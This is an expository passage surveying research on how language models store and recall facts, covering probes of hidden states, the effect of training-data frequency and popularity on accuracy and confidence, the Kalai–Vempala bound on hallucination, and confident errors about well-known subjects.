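A correct answer can also be detectable partway through the network even when the final output ranks another answer higher. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA. They took the questions where the model failed to rank the first token of the correct answer highest, then looked for that token in the middle layers. One way to do this is to take the step that converts the model's final hidden state into vocabulary scores and apply it to the hidden state of a middle layer. The answer counted as readable if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same kind.

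By this method, 23% to 42% of the failures were readable. A version with a correction for each layer gave 33% to 43%, and a trained probe gave 27% to 31%. If the scores were random, the correct token would beat all eight decoys one time in nine, or 11%, and a control probe trained on scrambled labels reached only 10% to 15%. The three methods gave similar rates of readable failures but overlapped much less in which failures they identified. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable by all three, so finding that a particular failure is readable is weak evidence that the model "knew" the answer.

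A token's final score depends on how far the last hidden state points in that token's direction. For each failure, Ruscio and Thompson then raised this quantity for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. The correct token ranked first in 83% to 92% of cases after this change, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. However, the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases, partly because several names can start with the same token.

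This edit uses the correct answer to decide which token to raise, so it does not show that the model had the fact. Ruscio and Thompson compared failures with a readable answer to failures without one, matching them by how far the correct token trailed the winning token. The failures with a readable answer recovered less often in all eight models.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the models had stored some of these facts. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. They copied the hidden state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while a state copied from a different question did so in at most 12%. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts. Still, the fact was in the weights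 both times, and the wording of the prompt determined how strongly it affected the output. None of these methods can supply a missing answer, because each needs a candidate answer to look for.

### The model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

A question probe with a high AUROC might detect only that some questions are hard for every model. To check whether this was true of P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only Model A got right and 0.408 on those that only Model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only Model B got right and 0.409 on those that only Model A got right. P(IK) therefore contained a little information specific to each model.

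They also swapped the training data, so that each model learned to predict the other's success. Model B predicted Model A's success as well as Model A did (AUROC 0.863 for both). Model A was slightly worse than Model B at predicting Model B's success (0.846 against 0.872).

Ashuach and colleagues ran a larger experiment based on the same idea. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained question probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe read the model's own hidden states, and others read the hidden states of a different model given the same question. If a model's hidden states contain private information about its success, the probe that reads them should predict that success better than the others.

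On the full test sets, for two of the three models, another model's hidden states predicted success on factual questions about as well as the model's own. Gemma's states predicted its own success slightly better than other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside predictor for the other two models, so they may just represent questions better. Even an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and never answers questions, came close to matching the models' own states.

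The models may have no private information, or they may have it but succeed on so many of the same questions that it makes no difference. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Llama will succeed can also predict Qwen's success quite well without access to Qwen.

To separate the explanations, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other incorrectly. They did not retrain the probes on those questions because, when two models always have opposite results, a probe that detects Llama's success could predict Qwen's perfectly by reversing its output.

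On these questions, each model's own states did predict its success better than another model's, for all three models and all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

share closed = (AUROC_own − AUROC_other) / (1 − AUROC_other)

The advantage in AUROC itself is only about 0.02. In a version of the experiment that included a larger Qwen model, the difference for Gemma on TriviaQA was 0.034 and the share of the gap closed was 6.8%. Putting these into the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Gemma's hidden states, averaged over layers, were thus barely better than guessing on the questions where models disagree.

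At the best layer, the advantage grew to between 0.03 and 0.08 for the three smaller models. The largest advantage was again Gemma's on TriviaQA, where its own probe had an AUROC of about 0.56 and the outside probe about 0.48. Some of that difference came from the outside probe falling below chance. This is expected if the outside probe was tracking whether the other model answered correctly, because exactly one of the two models answers each of these questions correctly. The difference is still evidence of private information, but some of that information is the other model's, about itself.

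The advantage of a model's own hidden states was absent in the early layers and grew from around layers 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the account of recall in which a model assembles facts about a subject over successive layers. In mathematics, another model's states predicted success as well as the model's own, or better, even where the models disagreed. Perhaps the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can detect from the text, while whether a model can name the author of an obscure book depends on its training data.

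Much of what a question probe detects in factual questions seems to be familiarity with the things they mention. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, a substantial part of the predictive power remained. This is evidence against the idea that a question probe reads a confidence attached to each fact, but it could help users of models whose hidden states are secret. With enough graded answers from such a model, a user could train a probe on an open model's states and lose little accuracy.

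These results apply only to question probes. All the answers to one question share its difficulty, so difficulty cannot explain the rankings that Gekhman and colleagues measured. But their study did not test whether another model's hidden states could rank the same answers equally well.

### New topics, new tasks and the model's own mistakes

A probe is most useful if it works on questions unlike those in its training data, and early results were encouraging. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of models reading them. The statements covered subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. With Llama 2 7B, the network classified about 83% of statements correctly on a topic left out of training.

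Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced this result but doubted that it would carry over to a model's real errors. Many of the false statements were made by random substitution, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", which a model would rarely write. When the researchers replaced these with false statements that were plausible to the model itself, accuracy fell to 74–77%.

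Next they trained new probes on the model's own answers. They asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so that a question's difficulty would not reveal whether an answer was right. Even with this training data, the probes were correct only 55% to 59% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 50%.

This seems at odds with the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, since both studies compare right and wrong answers to the same questions. But the studies differ in their models, tasks and questions. Servedio and colleagues used the older Llama 2 and OPT, and their probe had to label each answer true or false using one cut-off for all questions. By contrast, a probe can get a high K just by ranking right answers above wrong ones within each question, whatever the level of its scores, as the Volvo example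 shows. Questions that a model gets right half the time are also probably among the hardest to judge. Some of the errors may be the kind Cheang and colleagues describe, in which the hidden state closely resembles that of a right answer.

Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, and they doubt that models have one universal signal of truthfulness. If a new task only shifts all the scores, a few graded examples are enough to correct the bias b. If correctness on the new task lies along a different direction, the weights w are also wrong, and the probe must be retrained.

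Training P(IK) on more kinds of questions can help it generalize. When Kadavath and colleagues trained it on arithmetic, story completion and programming as well as trivia, instead of trivia alone, its AUROC on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Its calibration on these problems also improved, but P(IK) went from being mostly too low to being too high.

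## How often a fact was seen in training

A readout can measure how familiar a subject is instead of whether an answer is correct, and familiarity starts with repetition in the training text. A fact's exposure count is the number of times it appeared in that text, in any wording. A page stating that Dante was born in Florence and a page calling Florence his birthplace each add one exposure.

Counting how often a fact appears in real training text is very hard. Many companies keep the text secret, and where it is public, a program has to recognise the fact in every wording across an enormous number of documents. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, usually called popularity, but they have no standard one. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition of rare knowledge in the work they surveyed. Some studies count tokens, and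 some count entities or documents.

| Stand-in | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Readers' interest in a subject | How much text exists, and which facts it contains |
| Number of language editions with a page on the subject | How widely Wikipedia covers a subject | Differences between facts about the same subject |
| Documents that mention the subject and the answer together | Text that might state the fact | Whether it does state the fact |
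| Scholarly works on a topic | The size of a literature | Whether the works repeat old facts or add new ones |

The first two measures depend only on the subject, so they are the same for Barack Obama's birthplace and his first employer. The third comes closer to measuring a single fact, but it requires knowing the answer.

### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made the third kind of count on real training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries, over 2.1 terabytes of documents, including the training sets of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

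To check the method, the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. A count of 100 documents may therefore include only about 33 that state the fact.

Even this rough count predicted accuracy well. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. Rare questions were not simply harder, since on another question set, people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest such documents.

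The number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also predicted accuracy across all questions. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. Training data can thus contain many documents about a person and still give a model little chance to learn a particular fact about them.

To test whether having more documents causes higher accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, first on the full training set and then with some documents removed. To choose which documents to remove, they sorted trivia questions by document count, picked 100 from each range, and deleted every document that mentioned both entities for any chosen question. This removed about 30% of the training set. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had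 many documents. The difference was small on questions that originally had few, because the first model already did poorly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

The document counts also depended little on which collection of text they came from. Across five collections, the rank correlations between counts for the same trivia questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. A count from Wikipedia is therefore a reasonable substitute when a model's own training text is secret.

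### Page views and PopQA

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict a model's accuracy from the question alone, so they used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views instead of a count that requires the answer. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure, because existing question sets mostly covered popular subjects. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using one template for each of 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation.

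In ten models, accuracy rose with the subject's page views for almost every relation. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of page views was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the strongest GPT-3 model got 19%.

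Accuracy was high on questions about which country something belongs to, and the subject's popularity made almost no difference. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models can guess such answers from clues in the subject's name. Models also tended to give the most common answer when few answers were possible, such as "red" for a colour. If an answer is easy to guess, getting it right for an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the fact in training.

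The two studies had different results on whether larger models learn rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains with size on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, while Mallen and colleagues found almost none on the least popular subjects. The difference may come from the question sets. Kandpal and colleagues measured those gains on a set dominated by popular subjects, and a fact with 50 relevant documents is not especially rare. Even if the trend they found continued, BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on the rarer questions.

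### Model size and topic frequency together

A 2026 study put size and frequency into one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. An automated service checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference. The quality score, from 0 to 1, multiplies the accuracy of these details by the reference's relevance to the topic. (One of the researchers co-founded the service. In a check by four human reviewers, it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.)

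The formula comes from 16 models in four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how often its facts appear in training text. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a quality of 0.58 on a topic with 1.2 million works and 0.15 on a topic with 32 works. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 0.81 and 0.35 on the same topics. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten raises z as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

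Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Within single model families, the two together explain between 74% and 94%, so much of the remaining variation seems to come from differences in how the families were trained. Of the 38 models, 37 did better on more common topics.

The choice of task probably exaggerates the effect of frequency. A model asked about climate change can list the ten most famous of 1.2 million works, but on the topic with 32 works, ten correct references would be almost a third of the literature. A larger literature also contains more facts to remember, so S does not measure repetition alone.

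Comparing individual papers avoids some of these problems. If repetition matters, small models should recall only papers that other texts mention very often, and larger models should also recall papers mentioned less often. Smith and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.1. The references it recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion.

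The largest model of known size is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Across all 24 topics, its quality had a correlation of only 0.02 with topic frequency. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarer topic of rural school dropout, but this gap is a poor guide to how it does on the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that nearly all its references are correct whatever the topic's frequency.

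### What popularity does to confidence

Rarity would do little harm if confidence fell as fast as accuracy on rare facts, because a user could discard the uncertain answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured both confidence and accuracy in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*. They asked three chat models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models answered by greedy decoding, and confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The researchers measured the popularity of an entity, such as a film or a city, by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

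| Questions | Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Correlation of subject's popularity with accuracy | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | GPT-3.5 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 0.134 | 0.210 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 90.7 | 0.317 | 0.404 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 42.9 | 82.3 | 0.433 | 0.413 |
| Song performers | GPT-3.5 | 73.4 | 94.8 | 0.171 | 0.249 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 39.0 | 79.7 | 0.277 | 0.369 |
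| | Qwen2 7B | 25.8 | 78.0 | 0.362 | 0.300 |
| Players' birthplaces | GPT-3.5 | 34.9 | 79.1 | 0.288 | 0.351 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 13.4 | 60.1 | 0.118 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen2 7B | 9.9 | 74.8 | 0.014 | 0.151 |

The films are the most popular subjects and the basketball players the least. GPT-3.5's accuracy is 60 percentage points lower on the players than on the films, but its confidence is only 20 points lower. Qwen2 gets one birthplace in ten right, with an average confidence of 75%. The effect is smaller within a set of questions, but GPT-3.5's accuracy still rises faster than its confidence as subjects become more popular, so its overconfidence shrinks.

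Some of the excess arises because the study measures confidence by averaging token probabilities. If a model gives "George" a probability of 0.50 and then "Washington" 0.98, the average is 0.74, although the probability of the full name is only 0.49. Later tokens of a name are often easy to predict after the first, so averaging overstates the model's confidence in most names. This affects the level of confidence more than the comparison between popular and obscure subjects.

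In seven of the nine rows, the subject's popularity correlates more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues take this to mean that a model may become confident just because the question looks familiar. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a rank correlation with a two-valued outcome cannot reach 1. If a share a of the answers is correct, the highest possible value is about

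√(3a(1 − a))

For GPT-3.5 on films, where a is 0.948, this ceiling is 0.38. Confidence has no such ceiling because it can take any value between 0 and 1. A crude correction is to divide each accuracy correlation by its ceiling. Confidence then has the higher correlation in only four of the nine rows, and in one of those the difference is tiny. The large gaps between confidence and accuracy are better evidence that familiarity inflates confidence.

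#### Adding popularity to the confidence

Ni and colleagues also counted the Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. This count correlated with accuracy better than the subject's popularity did in all nine cases, with a correlation of up to 0.76. It did better because, when a model was wrong, it tended to name an entity that was more popular than the correct one but appeared less often alongside the subject. For example, a model asked about an obscure player might name a well-known city that has no connection with that player.

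They then trained small networks to predict whether an answer was correct, using half of the questions for training and half for testing:

| Information used | Correct predictions, average (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's statement of whether it can answer | 53.9 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 76.0 |
| Token probabilities | 78.4 |
| Documents that mention subject and answer together | 79.9 |
| Token probabilities and all three popularity measures | 83.7 |

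(The first four rows use a single cut-off instead of a network.) Adding popularity to token probabilities improved the predictions by 5.24 percentage points on average. Token probabilities therefore leave out some information about errors that can be obtained without looking inside the model. Most of the gain came from the count of shared documents. Adding only that count brought the combined score to 83.0%. On questions about film directors, the gain was 12.7 points for Qwen2 but 0.4 for GPT-3.5, which was right so often that predicting "correct" every time would have scored about 95%.

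Searching for documents that mention both the subject and the proposed answer is close to looking the answer up. To keep the method closed-book, Ni and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with the entities, and with the link between them, from 1 to 10. Adding these ratings to token probabilities raised the score only from 78.4% to 80.3%, and including examples of correct ratings in the prompt did not help.

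### Experiments that set the exposure count

Popular facts differ from obscure ones in many ways besides repetition. For instance, their wording varies more, and their answers may be easier to guess. An experimenter can remove most of these differences by inventing facts and choosing how often each one appears.

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies in which each person has a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes, none of which can be worked out from the others. They tested the models with sentence templates that had not appeared with that person in training, so repeating a memorised sentence was not enough. The models went through a plateau before learning anything about individuals, and its length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Since doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, the models left the plateau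 after a roughly constant number of exposures per person.

The plateau became shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues attributed the plateau to the time a model needs to form the attention patterns that carry information from a name to an answer. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Seeing some people often seems to help a model form these patterns, which then work for everyone else. The model still learned facts about the least frequent people most slowly. How well a model recalls a fact thus depends partly on how often it saw other facts, and one model can recall a fact well while another that saw it equally often barely recalls it.

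Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, used invented biographies to test whether training exposure can be read from a model's hidden states. Suslov fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, on some biographies and withheld others. After five passes through the data, the model correctly answered all 384 questions in a sample from its training set. A small network then used the hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether the question concerned people the model had seen, people it had not seen, or both.

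The network was right 67% to 69% of the time. It did better when the people in a question were all seen in training or all unseen (70% to 75%) than when a question mixed the two (50% to 53%). These results are modest, given that the model had perfect recall on the sample of training questions. They don't support the idea that a model stores an easily readable tally of what it has seen, though they come from one tiny model and a different classifier might do better.

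Suslov distinguishes between whether a model saw a fact in training and whether it answers correctly. Because a model can forget a fact it has seen or correctly guess one it hasn't, even a perfect readout of exposure would give the wrong prediction for some answers.

### Facts seen only once

A fact that appears only once in the training text gives a model the least possible evidence to learn from. The number of such facts also indicates how many facts the text left out. The statistician I. J. Good published the method for estimating this, now called Good–Turing estimation, in 1953.

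Suppose a collection contains ten statements. Four state fact A, three state fact B, and facts C, D and E appear once each. If any one statement is removed, the other nine still contain its fact unless that fact is C, D or E. Three of the ten statements are therefore new relative to the rest, so a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact is 3/10.

The general argument is short. Let p_i be the probability that a randomly drawn statement expresses fact i, and let the collection contain n independent draws. Fact i is absent from all n with probability (1 − p_i)ⁿ. The chance that the next statement expresses an unseen fact is therefore, on average,

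Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ

Fact i appears exactly once with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n draws could be the one that expresses it. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by n gives the average share of draws whose fact appears only once:

Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and for large n they are practically equal. It is therefore enough to count the facts that appear once, without knowing the p_i or the number of facts that exist.

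### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that some language models must produce a minimum share of false statements, even if everything in their training text is true. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can supply. A sum that nobody has ever written down is different, because a model can learn arithmetic. Their proof makes these assumptions:

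1. The training documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and each contains at most one such statement.
2. All the statements in the training text are true.
3. Far more false statements are possible than true ones. The number of true statements is at most e⁻ˢ times the number of false ones, for some large s.
4. Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

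The model writes freely, without a question or other prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of its output that is false is then at least

M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

M is the Good–Turing estimate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents n. C is the model's miscalibration, in a special sense explained below. The last two terms are usually tiny.

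Suppose that a model trains on 10 million documents, that M is 0.20 and C is 0.05, and that there are a million possible falsehoods for every truth. For 99% certainty, δ is 0.01. The third term is then 0.0003 and the last is 0.0020, so the false share is at least

0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.0020 ≈ 0.148

About one in seven statements from a model whose output matches the statistics of human writing must be false. Facts absent from the training data make up about 20% of the statements people will write in future, so about 20% of the model's statements must also be about things it has not seen. The model can't distinguish the few true statements of this kind from the false ones, which are a million times as numerous, so nearly all of those it produces are false.

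The bound cannot be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that repeats its training facts most of the time but, with probability M, picks an unseen statement at random. This model is nearly calibrated in their sense, and its expected share of false statements is at most M.

The proof covers only one source of error. If nearly every fact of some kind appears several times, M is close to 0 and the bound doesn't imply that a model will make errors about those facts. Kalai and Vempala expect this for books and articles, whose titles appear in catalogues, on home pages and in other people's bibliographies. They suggest that models invent references for other reasons, such as having too little capacity to store them all. The references that Smith and colleagues collected are consistent with this, since larger models recalled less-cited papers.

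The fourth assumption is the least realistic, because real facts often have some pattern. A surname is a clue to nationality, for example, so some unseen statements are much more likely than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assumed that some unseen statements are plausible candidates. Under this assumption, the share of facts seen once governs how many new true statements a model can produce, as well as how many false ones. The models they trained on chemical formulas and DNA sequences produced more correct new results when the data had more examples that appeared only once.

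### Testing the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which are simple enough that thousands could be trained. A bigram model generates each item based only on the one before it. They trained theirs on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then used it to generate 10,000 new records. A false record might pair a real film with the wrong director.

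Miao and Kearns varied how unevenly the records repeated, which moved the share of facts seen only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of false records rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, and the 50% rate at the top of the range is consistent with the bound only because the models were badly miscalibrated there. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect and do not test its exact size.

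The experiment doesn't show that seeing facts only once caused the whole rise. With a fixed total of 10,000 records, more repetition means fewer different facts to remember. Bigram models also tend to splice together records that share an item. Still, models fine-tuned on invented biographies, including two versions of GPT-2, showed the same general pattern.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the calibration of a small model, T5-small, by repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last third of fine-tuning. False statements in its free writing fell by about 40%, although its accuracy when asked to complete a particular fact hardly changed. The model was producing the repeated facts more often and unfamiliar ones less often, without having learned much more. In GPT-2, this late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to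 10%.

### A different meaning of "calibrated"

In the Kalai–Vempala bound, "calibrated" describes how often a model generates each statement. A model is calibrated if, for any probability z, the statements it generates with probability z also appear in real text with probability z on average. The miscalibration C measures how much probability would have to move to make this true. C does not involve a question or an estimate of the chance that an answer is correct.

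A model can easily be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Suppose a model writes only that Paris is the capital of France, always with a confidence of 1. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it is always right. But its output is extremely miscalibrated in the bound's sense, because this fact makes up only a tiny share of human writing. A model might also generate true and false statements about people's lunches at exactly the rates the bound requires, while a readout gives every true statement a confidence of 1 and every false one a confidence of 0.

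The bound therefore does not limit how well a readout can detect errors. Kalai and Vempala cite evidence that models carry signals of their own hallucinations, and regard it as consistent with their result. A model that imitates human writing will hallucinate even if its hidden states clearly mark the hallucinations.

The bound also allows for abstention. The proof counts a document with no factual statement as free of falsehood, so a model that always writes "I don't know" never states anything false. If only 10% of real documents contain no factual statement, this model's miscalibration, C, is at least 0.9. M cannot exceed 0.9, because only 90% of the documents contain any factual statement. M − C is therefore zero or less, and the bound no longer sets a minimum share of false statements.

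A more useful model would state the facts it has learned well and decline the rest. It would also be miscalibrated in the sense of the bound, because human writing seldom admits ignorance. Kalai and Vempala present their result as a reason for post-training, which can reduce false statements while worsening this kind of calibration. They warn against reading the result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A model that declines some questions could still have perfectly calibrated confidence in the answers it gives.

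## Confident errors about well-known subjects

The association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead a language model to the right answer about where he taught law and the wrong one about where he was born. He is equally famous in both questions, so a readout that detects only familiarity would give both answers the same high confidence. Cheang and colleagues introduce their study with a similar pair, in which Chicago is the correct answer to where Obama studied. (He earned his degrees in New York and Massachusetts, so the example contains an error of the kind it illustrates.)

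### Errors with and without an association

The experiment used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Cheang and colleagues left out relations, such as citizenship, that a model can often guess from a name. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of the prompts correctly.

For each wrong answer, they measured how much the model had relied on the subject's name. They blocked attention to the name and compared the next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

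JS = ½ Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ_v Q(v) ln(Q(v)/M(v)), with M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if P and Q have no tokens in common. Suppose we group all tokens other than "Chicago" together. If blocking the name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.3, the divergence is 0.21. If the probability drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the divergence is only 0.02.

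The cut-off was the average divergence among correct answers. Wrong answers above it are associated errors, which depend heavily on what the model has learned about the subject. Wrong answers below it are unassociated errors, in which the model produces a plausible name or date without relying much on the subject. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

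Associated errors are much more common for well-known people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, and the outer two groups had these results:

| Subjects | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Among the most-viewed people, associated errors make up 29% of all errors. Even if a rule removed every unassociated error and kept every correct answer, 14 of the remaining 66 answers, about one in five, would still be wrong.

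### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues tested several readouts on each kind of error separately. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, then tested it on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Readout | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
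| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Token probability detects associated errors no better than guessing. Agreement among five sampled answers does a little better, with an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern, and its best probe scores 0.63 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

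A test that pools all the errors can hide this failure. With errors in the proportions that LLaMA produced, token probability would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.80, which looks respectable even though token probability provides no useful information about one error in six.

The hidden states suggest why detection fails. When LLaMA makes an associated error, its early layers represent the subject about as strongly as when it answers correctly, and attention carries about as much of that representation to the last token. The representation and the amount carried are both weaker for unassociated errors. In those cases, the wording of the prompt dominates the last token's hidden state, so the states form a cluster that a probe can easily find. The states for associated errors largely overlap with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether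 the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. These states reveal much less about whether the recalled name or date answers the question.

### Training a model to refuse

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues tried to teach LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned one version on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal. The other version used 1,000 associated errors in place of the unassociated ones.

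After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Even when trained directly on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

If the refusal rates from the first version held for the most-viewed people, accuracy on the questions the model still answered would rise from 52% to about 69%. Roughly six in ten of the remaining errors would be associated errors.

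### How unequal exposure favours a wrong answer

If associations cause these errors, repeating an association more often in training should pull a model further towards the wrong answer. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested this on 50 pairs of fictional people, with 40 training sentences per person. At the greatest imbalance, 28 sentences linked one member of a pair to institution F and 2 linked that person to institution B, with the numbers reversed for the other member. The remaining 10 sentences about each person stated a neutral fact.

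After this training, each test prompt gave short biographies of both people and asked which one matched a description. Two facts settled the answer. The description also mentioned one of the institutions, but both biographies included it, so it didn't help distinguish the two people. The researchers computed the average log-probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name. They measured how much this difference rose when the prompt mentioned the institution linked more often to the wrong person instead of the one linked more often to the right person.

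| Model | Equal exposure | Greatest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

A rise of 0.564 multiplies the ratio of the wrong name's probability to the right name's by about 1.8 per token. For Llama, the factor is only 1.07. The pull grew with the imbalance in all three models and trended upward in each of the nine training runs.

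This is good evidence that unequal exposure can bias a model towards a particular person. It doesn't show how often the bias is large enough to change an answer, and the experiment did not measure confidence. The prompts also supplied the relevant facts, so the models did not have to recall them as they would for closed-book questions.

Real models make errors of this type. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when given only the two names to choose from. In many of the cases they got wrong, the models answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. In the paper's example, the description is of a physicist who did *not*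 formulate special relativity, and a model may still choose Einstein over Fermi because it associates Einstein so strongly with the theory.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such associations affect error detection. They trained small models on invented people whose surnames determined attributes such as birthplace with a chosen probability. As the association grew stronger, token probabilities, probes and the other detection methods they tried became less useful. Models trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and increasing model size from 100 million to a billion parameters did not help.

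When a model answers instead of refusing, it may sometimes be making a reasonable guess. If nine in ten people with a certain surname were born in the same city, a model can name that city with a confidence of 0.9 and be well calibrated, even for someone it has never encountered. But it would be just as confident about the one in ten born elsewhere, so its confidence could not be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

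### Falsehoods repeated in the training text

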